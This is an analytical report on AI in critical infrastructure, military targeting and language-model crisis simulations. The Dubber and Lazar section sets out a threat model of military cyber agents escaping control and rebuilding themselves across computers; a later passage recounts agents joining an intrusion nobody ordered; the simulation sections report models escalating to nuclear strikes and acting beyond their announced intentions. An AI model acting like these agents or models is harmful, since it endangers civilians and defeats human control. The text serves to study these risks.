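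The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for some AI systems used in infrastructure, but they do not apply yet. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that only forecasts demand may fall outside this class. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the systems are accurate and secure. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

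### Gateways, interlocks and manual control

Software permissions can limit what an AI component does, but they fail if the software has a flaw or someone configures it wrongly. Plants can add protections that do not depend on that software.

A *one-way gateway* is hardware that lets data cross the boundary of a protected network in only one direction. In a typical design for sending data out, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other, so no signal can return. A model outside the network can use plant data to predict that a pump will fail, but it cannot control the pump. An operator has to read the prediction and make any changes.

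A one-way gateway has drawbacks besides its price. Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm each message, so engineers need special programs on both sides, and the receiver cannot request lost data again. Suppliers can no longer repair or update equipment remotely over that link, so they may have to send a technician. The gateway also prevents automatic control from outside, which is sometimes the reason for buying the AI. It does not protect against an infected laptop that a contractor brings into the plant, or against bad advice that an operator follows.

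An *interlock* is a separate mechanism that blocks a hazardous action whatever the controlling software commands. It might cut power to an overheating motor or keep a furnace door locked while the burner is on. It would work equally well whether the command came from a confused model or a human intruder. In October 2026, hackers took remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Interlocks might have prevented some of the fires, depending on how the fires started, but probably not the food spoilage.

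Interlocks sometimes stop equipment unnecessarily, which reduces output, and staff may bypass an interlock that does this often. Interlocks also need regular testing. Engineers can build them only for hazards they have foreseen, and a limit that protects one machine may harm the wider system. In 2003, for example, a protective relay helped start the cascade by disconnecting the Ohio line.

Manual control is the last resort when automated control fails. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Technicians restored supply within hours by driving to the substations and operating the breakers by hand. A utility can only do this if it keeps enough trained people, equipment with manual controls, and drawings that can be used without the failed network. These become harder to justify with each year that automation works reliably.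 A plant that introduces AI so it can employ fewer operators may lose the manual fallback that makes using AI acceptable.

### Military cyber agents

Those fallbacks matter most if an attacker can keep coming back. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that armed forces might build such attackers and lose control of them. These would be AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction.

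According to this argument, software that goes out of control could be harder to stop than a robot weapon, because it can copy itself, while the robot soon runs short of fuel or ammunition. States have a motive to aim such software at an enemy's electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives them leverage. A small country without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its government. Rivalry would push states to deploy agents before testing them fully. If an agent escaped and spread parts of itself over many computers, defenders would have to find every part, because the surviving parts could rebuild the rest.

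Dubber and Lazar concede that there was no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent. They consider planning a whole operation the weakest part of the technology as of mid-2025, and accept that a model spread over distant computers would be slow. They reject the objection that agents are too fragile, citing WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. They also reject the objection that defenders would notice such large files moving, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection. They doubt that a ban would work, since code leaks easily and states can hide cyber weapons.

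These replies leave gaps. WannaCry and NotPetya were tiny programs that ran on almost any vulnerable office computer, while a capable model needs scarce, power-hungry chips whose owners would probably notice the load. This makes a model harder to run in secret than to copy in secret. Getting into a network is also not enough to damage machinery, since Thapa and colleagues conclude that attacks on industrial equipment still depend on knowledge of the process and the particular site. A well-separated safety system would limit the physical damage, and an agent that blacked out a region would switch off some of the computers it was using. Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophic risk as one of low or unknown probability with enormous losses, so their argument, even if it succeeds, shows that a catastrophe is possible without estimating how likely it is.

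Later events have made some of their premises more plausible. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated in an intrusion nobody ordered, though the models ran on OpenAI's computers and not on stolen ones. In November, according to the Los Angeles Times, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent platform, against energy companies and other targets since at least August. This is evidence of misuse, not of an agent out of control, because people chose to use the tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, security experts question how realistic this is, because the internet is fragmented and the swarm would need great resources.

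Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate segments and keeping manual controls and paper records. This advice depends less on the disputed steps. They admit that it is old and that operators have often neglected it because of its cost.

### The outages of November 2026

Many people suspected AI when several large systems failed in the United States in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide. Failures at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency followed within days. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible.

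The published causes were more ordinary. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, a defect had been present in its gateway servers since July. On 12 November, about 14 per cent of the capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason when a routine switchover sent extra traffic to the remaining servers. As servers stopped responding, their traffic overloaded the others, until more than 80 per cent were down. Ohio's power lines had failed in much the same way in 2003. The server failure also caused Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to stop working.

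The FAA linked its failure to a new router in Arkansas and old network equipment that became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Its administrator reported "zero evidence" of AI involvement. The transport secretary said the agency's new AI tool, SMART, had played no part, but four days after the failure he admitted that the root cause was still unclear. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update and the National Security Agency routine maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reports that a test of the disaster-recovery site at Workday, a software company, unexpectedly connected to live databases.

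The main argument for a hidden common cause was the timing. One security executive told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence was "statistically improbable". Calculating that probability would require knowing how many large organisations suffer outages in a normal week, and how many outages go unreported when nobody is looking for a pattern. According to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*, four of the 13 failures on a widely shared list rested only on customers' complaints, and two of the banks concerned said their systems were working normally. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but did not rule it out, a reasonable position while investigations continued.

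To show that AI directly caused a failure, investigators would need to find an AI component with authority over the failed system, a record of something it did or recommended beforehand, and reason to think the failure would not have happened otherwise. Logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, as CISA and its partners recommend, would make this much easier. Without such records, finding no evidence of AI involvement may only mean that nobody could have detected it.

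AI may still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations have to repair many systems at once. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays a report by The Guardian, cites specialists who agree. Confirming this for a particular outage would require evidence that a hurried security repair caused it and that AI had found the flaw. The best-documented cases do not fit this explanation well. Microsoft's defect was four months old and appeared under heavy traffic, Workday was running a test, and the FAA's contractor was installing a router. The descriptions from Apple and JPMorgan Chase are too vague to show whether their outages fit.

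## AI in military targeting and command, and what human approval achieves

Armed forces use AI mainly to find and rank targets, while a person decides whether to attack. Defenders of this arrangement consider that decision its main safeguard. How much human approval achieves depends on what the person can check in the time available and how many choices the software has already made.

### From sensor to strike

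Imagine a drone filming an orchard near a front line, where a farmer's lorry is carrying irrigation pipes. A vision model detects the lorry, and another model misidentifies it as a rocket launcher because the pipes look like a long tube on its flat bed. A third component ranks it near the top of a list of possible targets, since launchers can fire at any moment and a radio intercept suggests that an artillery unit is nearby. The software then recommends an attack by a particular aircraft with a particular bomb, and estimates that the farmhouse beside the orchard is empty. An officer looks at the picture, the label and the estimate, and approves the attack, and the aircraft bombs the lorry.

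This chain has six steps: detection, identification, ranking, recommendation, approval and engagement. The software used for ranking and recommendation is a *decision-support system*, which analyses data and recommends actions to a human commander or operator.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a more advanced version, in which AI agents combine satellite images, intercepted messages and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each target has a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. When a target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the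 chance that the target escapes. They make a real decision, but the software supplied both the options and the numbers they use to compare them.

### Where American forces use AI

The best-known American military AI system is Maven, which began in 2017 and automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

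Maven reportedly also includes a general-purpose language model. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites reporting that American forces used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war. The group considers fully autonomous weapons an old concern and argues that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military operation is more urgent. In June, Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reported on a further step in that spread.

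The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed military AI more broadly in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of 378 military AI uses as of February, and GAO surveyed officials about ten of them. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, lists several of the ten. The Army wants sensors on its planned XM30 fighting vehicle to detect and track enemy drones, and the Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed vessels. Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, a system that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help small units that have lost contact with their headquarters, and which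 therefore have nobody else to ask whether the agents' advice is sound.

Officials on six of the ten projects told GAO that their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most teams had at least begun to follow the Pentagon's guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers don't show that the systems are unsafe. But errors that appear only in the field will be hard to find if nobody monitors the systems there. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the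 Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' separate drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The command needs legislation, although the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, but this does not settle how much autonomy those systems may have.

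Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents on a live network, for computer security, not weapons. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a task force that trains agents in a sandbox, then deploys them on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. People check the agents' work and retrain the agents before each new task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said that no agent had yet strayed and that his staff are gradually reducing the guardrails. This approach is sensible, but the agents' good behaviour under tight limits is only weak evidence that they will behave well when those limits are loosened.

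### How errors build up along the chain

In the orchard, each component treated the previous component's output as certain. Suppose the identification model gave an 80 per cent probability that the vehicle was a launcher, the ranking component gave an 80 per cent probability that the launcher belonged to the artillery unit, and the recommendation component gave an 80 per cent probability that the farmhouse was empty. If each probability depends on the earlier steps being right, the chance that all three were right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. But if each component passes on only its best answer, the officer sees a launcher, an artillery unit and an empty house, perhaps with an 80 per cent figure that refers only to the house.

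The components can also seem to confirm one another. The radio signal came from somewhere within a few kilometres, and the software linked it to the orchard because the vehicle there was already labelled "launcher". The signal then looks like independent evidence for that label on the officer's screen. Developers can reduce this problem by passing the original evidence and the probabilities down the chain, and by marking conclusions that rest on the same picture. But this complicates the display, which is a drawback in a system that commanders buy for speed.

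The 80 per cent figures may themselves be wrong. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that AI models tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. For example, a model trained to recognise flooded buildings from aerial pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia. They are more sceptical of software that predicts what people will do than of software that calculates where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys well-understood physical laws. They also worry about language models advertised as all-purpose assistants, since officers are likely to use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

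Linking the components removes time in which people used to discover mistakes. When analysts passed reports by telephone, the attack might come hours after the first picture. In that time, the farmer could have unloaded his pipes, or someone who knew the region could have asked why a launcher was next to an irrigation pump. Nobody designed those delays as safeguards, and they also let real launchers escape. Removing them creates what Perrow called tight coupling. A fast targeting chain can kill the wrong people even if no opponent reacts, and if both sides remove the delays, they add the risk of a flash war.

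### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose a headquarters receives 300 recommendations a day and 1 per cent of them, or three, are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each and catches 30 per cent of the errors lets through an average of 2.1 a day. Spending five minutes on each and catching 90 per cent would reduce that to 0.3, but would take 25 hours of review a day. These numbers are invented, as are those for the two intermediate options in the table.

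| Review | Working time per day | Errors approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for each | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.1 |
| 20 seconds for each, by two independent reviewers | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.5 |
| Five minutes for the 60 riskiest, 20 seconds for the rest | 6 hours 20 minutes | 0.9 |
| Five minutes for each | 25 hours | 0.3 |

Two reviewers will catch fewer errors than the table shows if they look at the same screen, because they will probably miss the same things. The mixed review assumes that two of the three errors are among the 60 riskiest cases. It works badly if the software picks the cases in which it has the least confidence, since an error made with high confidence then gets only 20 seconds of review. Even if reviewers spent five minutes on every case, they would miss about nine errors a month.

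Extra time also won't help unless the reviewer has something to check the label against. An officer with only the picture and the label could study the orchard for five minutes and still see a launcher. To catch the mistake, she would need a view from another angle, older pictures of the farm or someone to call.

The number of recommendations matters as much as the error rate. Suppose analysts without AI proposed 30 targets a day and got 2 per cent wrong, making 0.6 errors a day before review. An AI system that proposed 300 targets a day and got 1 per cent wrong would make 3 errors a day before review, five times as many as the analysts.

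Armed forces seldom reveal how long their officers take to review a target. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge targets in Gaza identified by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and write that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of confidence level, made before officers reviewed any targets.

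### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies whatever its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews had far less than five minutes to review a classification. The software at the time followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the crews did much the same job as someone reviewing AI recommendations.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no valid reply to its electronic identification request, and it lacked equipment that would have shown its crew more of the airspace. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had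 been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew was ordered to ready the launchers in case the missile came toward them. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to fire them, and the person who did so had not intended to approve an attack.

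Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents to both human and machine failures. The automated aid made an error, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings made it worse. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 allied flights and only nine enemy ballistic missile attacks, so even a rare misclassification was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft.

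Distrusting a machine can also be a fatal mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation reached a narrower conclusion, that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while the crew believed it was descending towards them.

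### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can also make people overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with some features partly or entirely hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

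Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was often the right thing to do.

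In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9 per cent, apparently because these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct.

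Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about as often as the public. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from trusting AI too much does not stop them from distrusting it. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include many rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. It covers 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice that one would expect the cadets to have had.

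The result on wrong advice is more encouraging, but it does not show that training caused the difference. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute questionnaire, so the result may not hold for officers in a war.

Two features of the experiment probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a headquarters. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a recommendation sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An officer who has just approved 200 good recommendations in a row is probably less alert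 than a cadet who often receives bad advice.

### Using the time that AI saves

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, leaves out decision-support systems, and they want it extended to cover them. Under their first recommendation, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The systems would keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the systems as they review weapons. They also recommend research on reliability and protection against tampering, purchasing standards, and training in how such systems fail. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports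 that a House draft of the defence bill would require guidelines for such systems.

Naming an accountable person gives that person a reason to ask for more time but doesn't provide it. Careful review at every stage could take even longer than the 25 hours in the example. Commanders would therefore have to accept fewer targets or assign more reviewers, and the memo does not estimate how many.

A headquarters could hide the machine's label until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. The experiments suggest this cheaper measure, although they did not test it directly. The headquarters could also insert recommendations that it knows to be wrong, block any real attack based on them, and count how many its reviewers catch. This would replace the invented 30 and 90 per cent with measurements. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

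One argument for decision-support systems is that unaided people also make targeting mistakes. A tired analyst may forget that a building is a clinic, while software can quickly compare every target with a list of protected sites. Kahn and colleagues argue that people with the right training can use AI safely, though they accept that procedures could still require staff to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. AI can also slow a decision when there is reason for doubt. Probasco and colleagues describe an American research programme for software that challenges intelligence analysts' conclusions. In the orchard, such a tool might have requested a second picture, or pointed out that only the label connected the radio signal to the lorry.

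AI could free staff for this kind of checking. If twenty people can do work that once took more than 2,000, a headquarters can probably spare the four people, working eight-hour shifts, needed to spend five minutes on every recommendation. But a commander can also use the freed staff to attack more targets, and the pressure to do so is strong in wartime. Better software would not settle that choice, because even if each attack became more accurate, the number of mistaken attacks could still rise if there were enough additional attacks.

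## What crisis simulations with language models show

Commanders usually ask software for targets after they have decided to fight. Language models could also advise on the earlier decision of whether to threaten, attack or back down. Nobody can safely test that advice in a real crisis, so researchers have the models play governments in simulated crises.

### How a simulation is built

Suppose a researcher tells a language model that it leads Alpha, a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour Beta has moved troops into a disputed province. The researcher lists the permitted actions, from withdrawing to launching missiles, and asks the model to choose one and explain why. A second model gets the same crisis from Beta's side. An ordinary program collects both choices, works out which country gains ground, adds the result to each model's prompt and starts the next round. In some simulations, another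 language model writes the consequences instead.

To compare games, researchers score each action on an escalation scale. The idea goes back to the American strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described a ladder of 44 rungs leading up to all-out nuclear war. The scores rank actions but do not measure harm. If a diplomatic protest scores 3 and a nuclear strike 450, that does not mean the strike is 150 times as bad. An average score therefore depends partly on which numbers the researchers picked. Counting how often a model reaches a particular rung avoids this problem.

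In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight simulated nations. The nations could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common. Most of the models made violent or nuclear choices, but rarely.

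Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison is valuable because the main experiments of 2026 had no human players.

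### Three models as nuclear-armed leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most widely reported of these simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

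On each turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then predicted the opponent's next action. Finally, it said what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved simultaneously.

The menu had 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the positions before the crisis, 11 non-nuclear steps from protest to all-out conventional war, and ten nuclear steps. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved the action up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

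Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. No model ever chose a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

The models also differed in how closely their actions matched their announcements. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range 70 per cent of its actions went further than announced. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time. It was also the only model to choose full strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been warned in its briefing that an enemy first strike was imminent.

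Opponents seldom retreated under nuclear pressure, de-escalating after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents the 25 per cent figure as the response to nuclear use, but the 268 actions include milder ones, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 18 per cent of actions scored at 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher.

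### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines, although its level of escalation hardly changed.

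The median of GPT-5.2's highest score per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 falls between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning before doing so. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

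Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat meant the end of their government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds without an enforced deadline even when told that survival required striking first. That supports his interpretation, but running each story many times with and without a deadline would be a firmer test.

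### What the 95 per cent counts

Headlines about the study often included the figure 95 per cent, which is 20 games out of 21. Payne uses this percentage for two different counts.

| What happened in the game | Games out of 21 |
|---|---|
| At least one side reached nuclear signalling or higher | 21 |
| Both sides reached nuclear signalling or higher | 20 |
| At least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use | 20 |
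| At least one side reached 850 or higher, which he calls strategic nuclear threats | 16 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 3 |

The 20 games counted as tactical use may include some in which no one fired a nuclear weapon, because the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side threatened strategic attack before the tactical threshold had any effect on the territorial score. Nuclear weapons were therefore used in at most 20 games, and possibly in a few fewer.

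Press accounts mixed up these measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure for signalling in its headline, for threats of nuclear strikes in its first sentence and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports at least one tactical detonation in 20 games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, but this happened in all of them.

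Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent. That figure may come from counting each side separately, since the three models reached 450 in about 32 of their 42 appearances, or 76 per cent.

Accidents produced two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule changed both into attacks on cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that both games then ended, so neither side could respond to the news that the attack was unintended. The rule was also likely to matter in any long crisis, because a 10 per cent risk per action gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident over ten nuclear-level actions.

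### Asking the same question five times

Payne's 21 games were too few to measure how often a model would repeat a choice in the same situation. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published in August 2026, uses short scenarios instead of an unfolding game in order to measure this. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another state builds them.

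In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model advised, and in some versions told it that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Each of eight models answered each of the 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order.

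Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent from GLM-4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both no escalation, at 58 per cent, and nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

The country a model advised affected the rate of nuclear threats and use more than the added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike. Averaged over the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may not reflect bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use, and a quarter of the answers for China in a small follow-up test cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The added sentences significantly raised the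 rate for only three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

Many answers changed when the researchers simply asked again:

| Model | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
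| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Across all the models, only 43 per cent of escalation prompts got the same answer all five times. Some differences were mild, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But for 11 per cent of prompts, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

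A model's behaviour in a crisis was a poor predictor of its other advice. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, yet it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven. The models hardly differed on whether to build nuclear weapons, with at least 99 per cent of each model's answers against it.

### The same decision in another language

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. The model advises Alpha, which competes with Beta for a fictional resource. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model decides only the tenth and last. Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons, and Beta has none. The model is told that a launch eliminates Beta and wins the game at once, and its instructions contain nothing about civilians or ethics.

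Touchent prepared three versions, in which Alpha is losing, tied or clearly winning. When Alpha is winning, it has no need to launch. He tested nine models on 1 March 2026 with the whole prompt in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese, and ran each combination 30 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
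|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 / 97 | 88 / 97 | 79 / 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 / 93 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 97 |
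| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 93 | 83 / 93 | 100 / 87 |

Using Japanese instead of English made the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro more restrained, but had little effect on the other five models, which launched in most runs whatever the language. Switching from English does not always reduce launches. French cut Sonnet's launch rate from 40 per cent to zero when Alpha was winning, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53 to 100 per cent.

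Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. A poor translation can't explain that difference, because the prompt was the same apart from the name of the language. Sonnet had launched in 40 per cent of runs without any instruction about reasoning, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate, even though the instruction had nothing to do with war.

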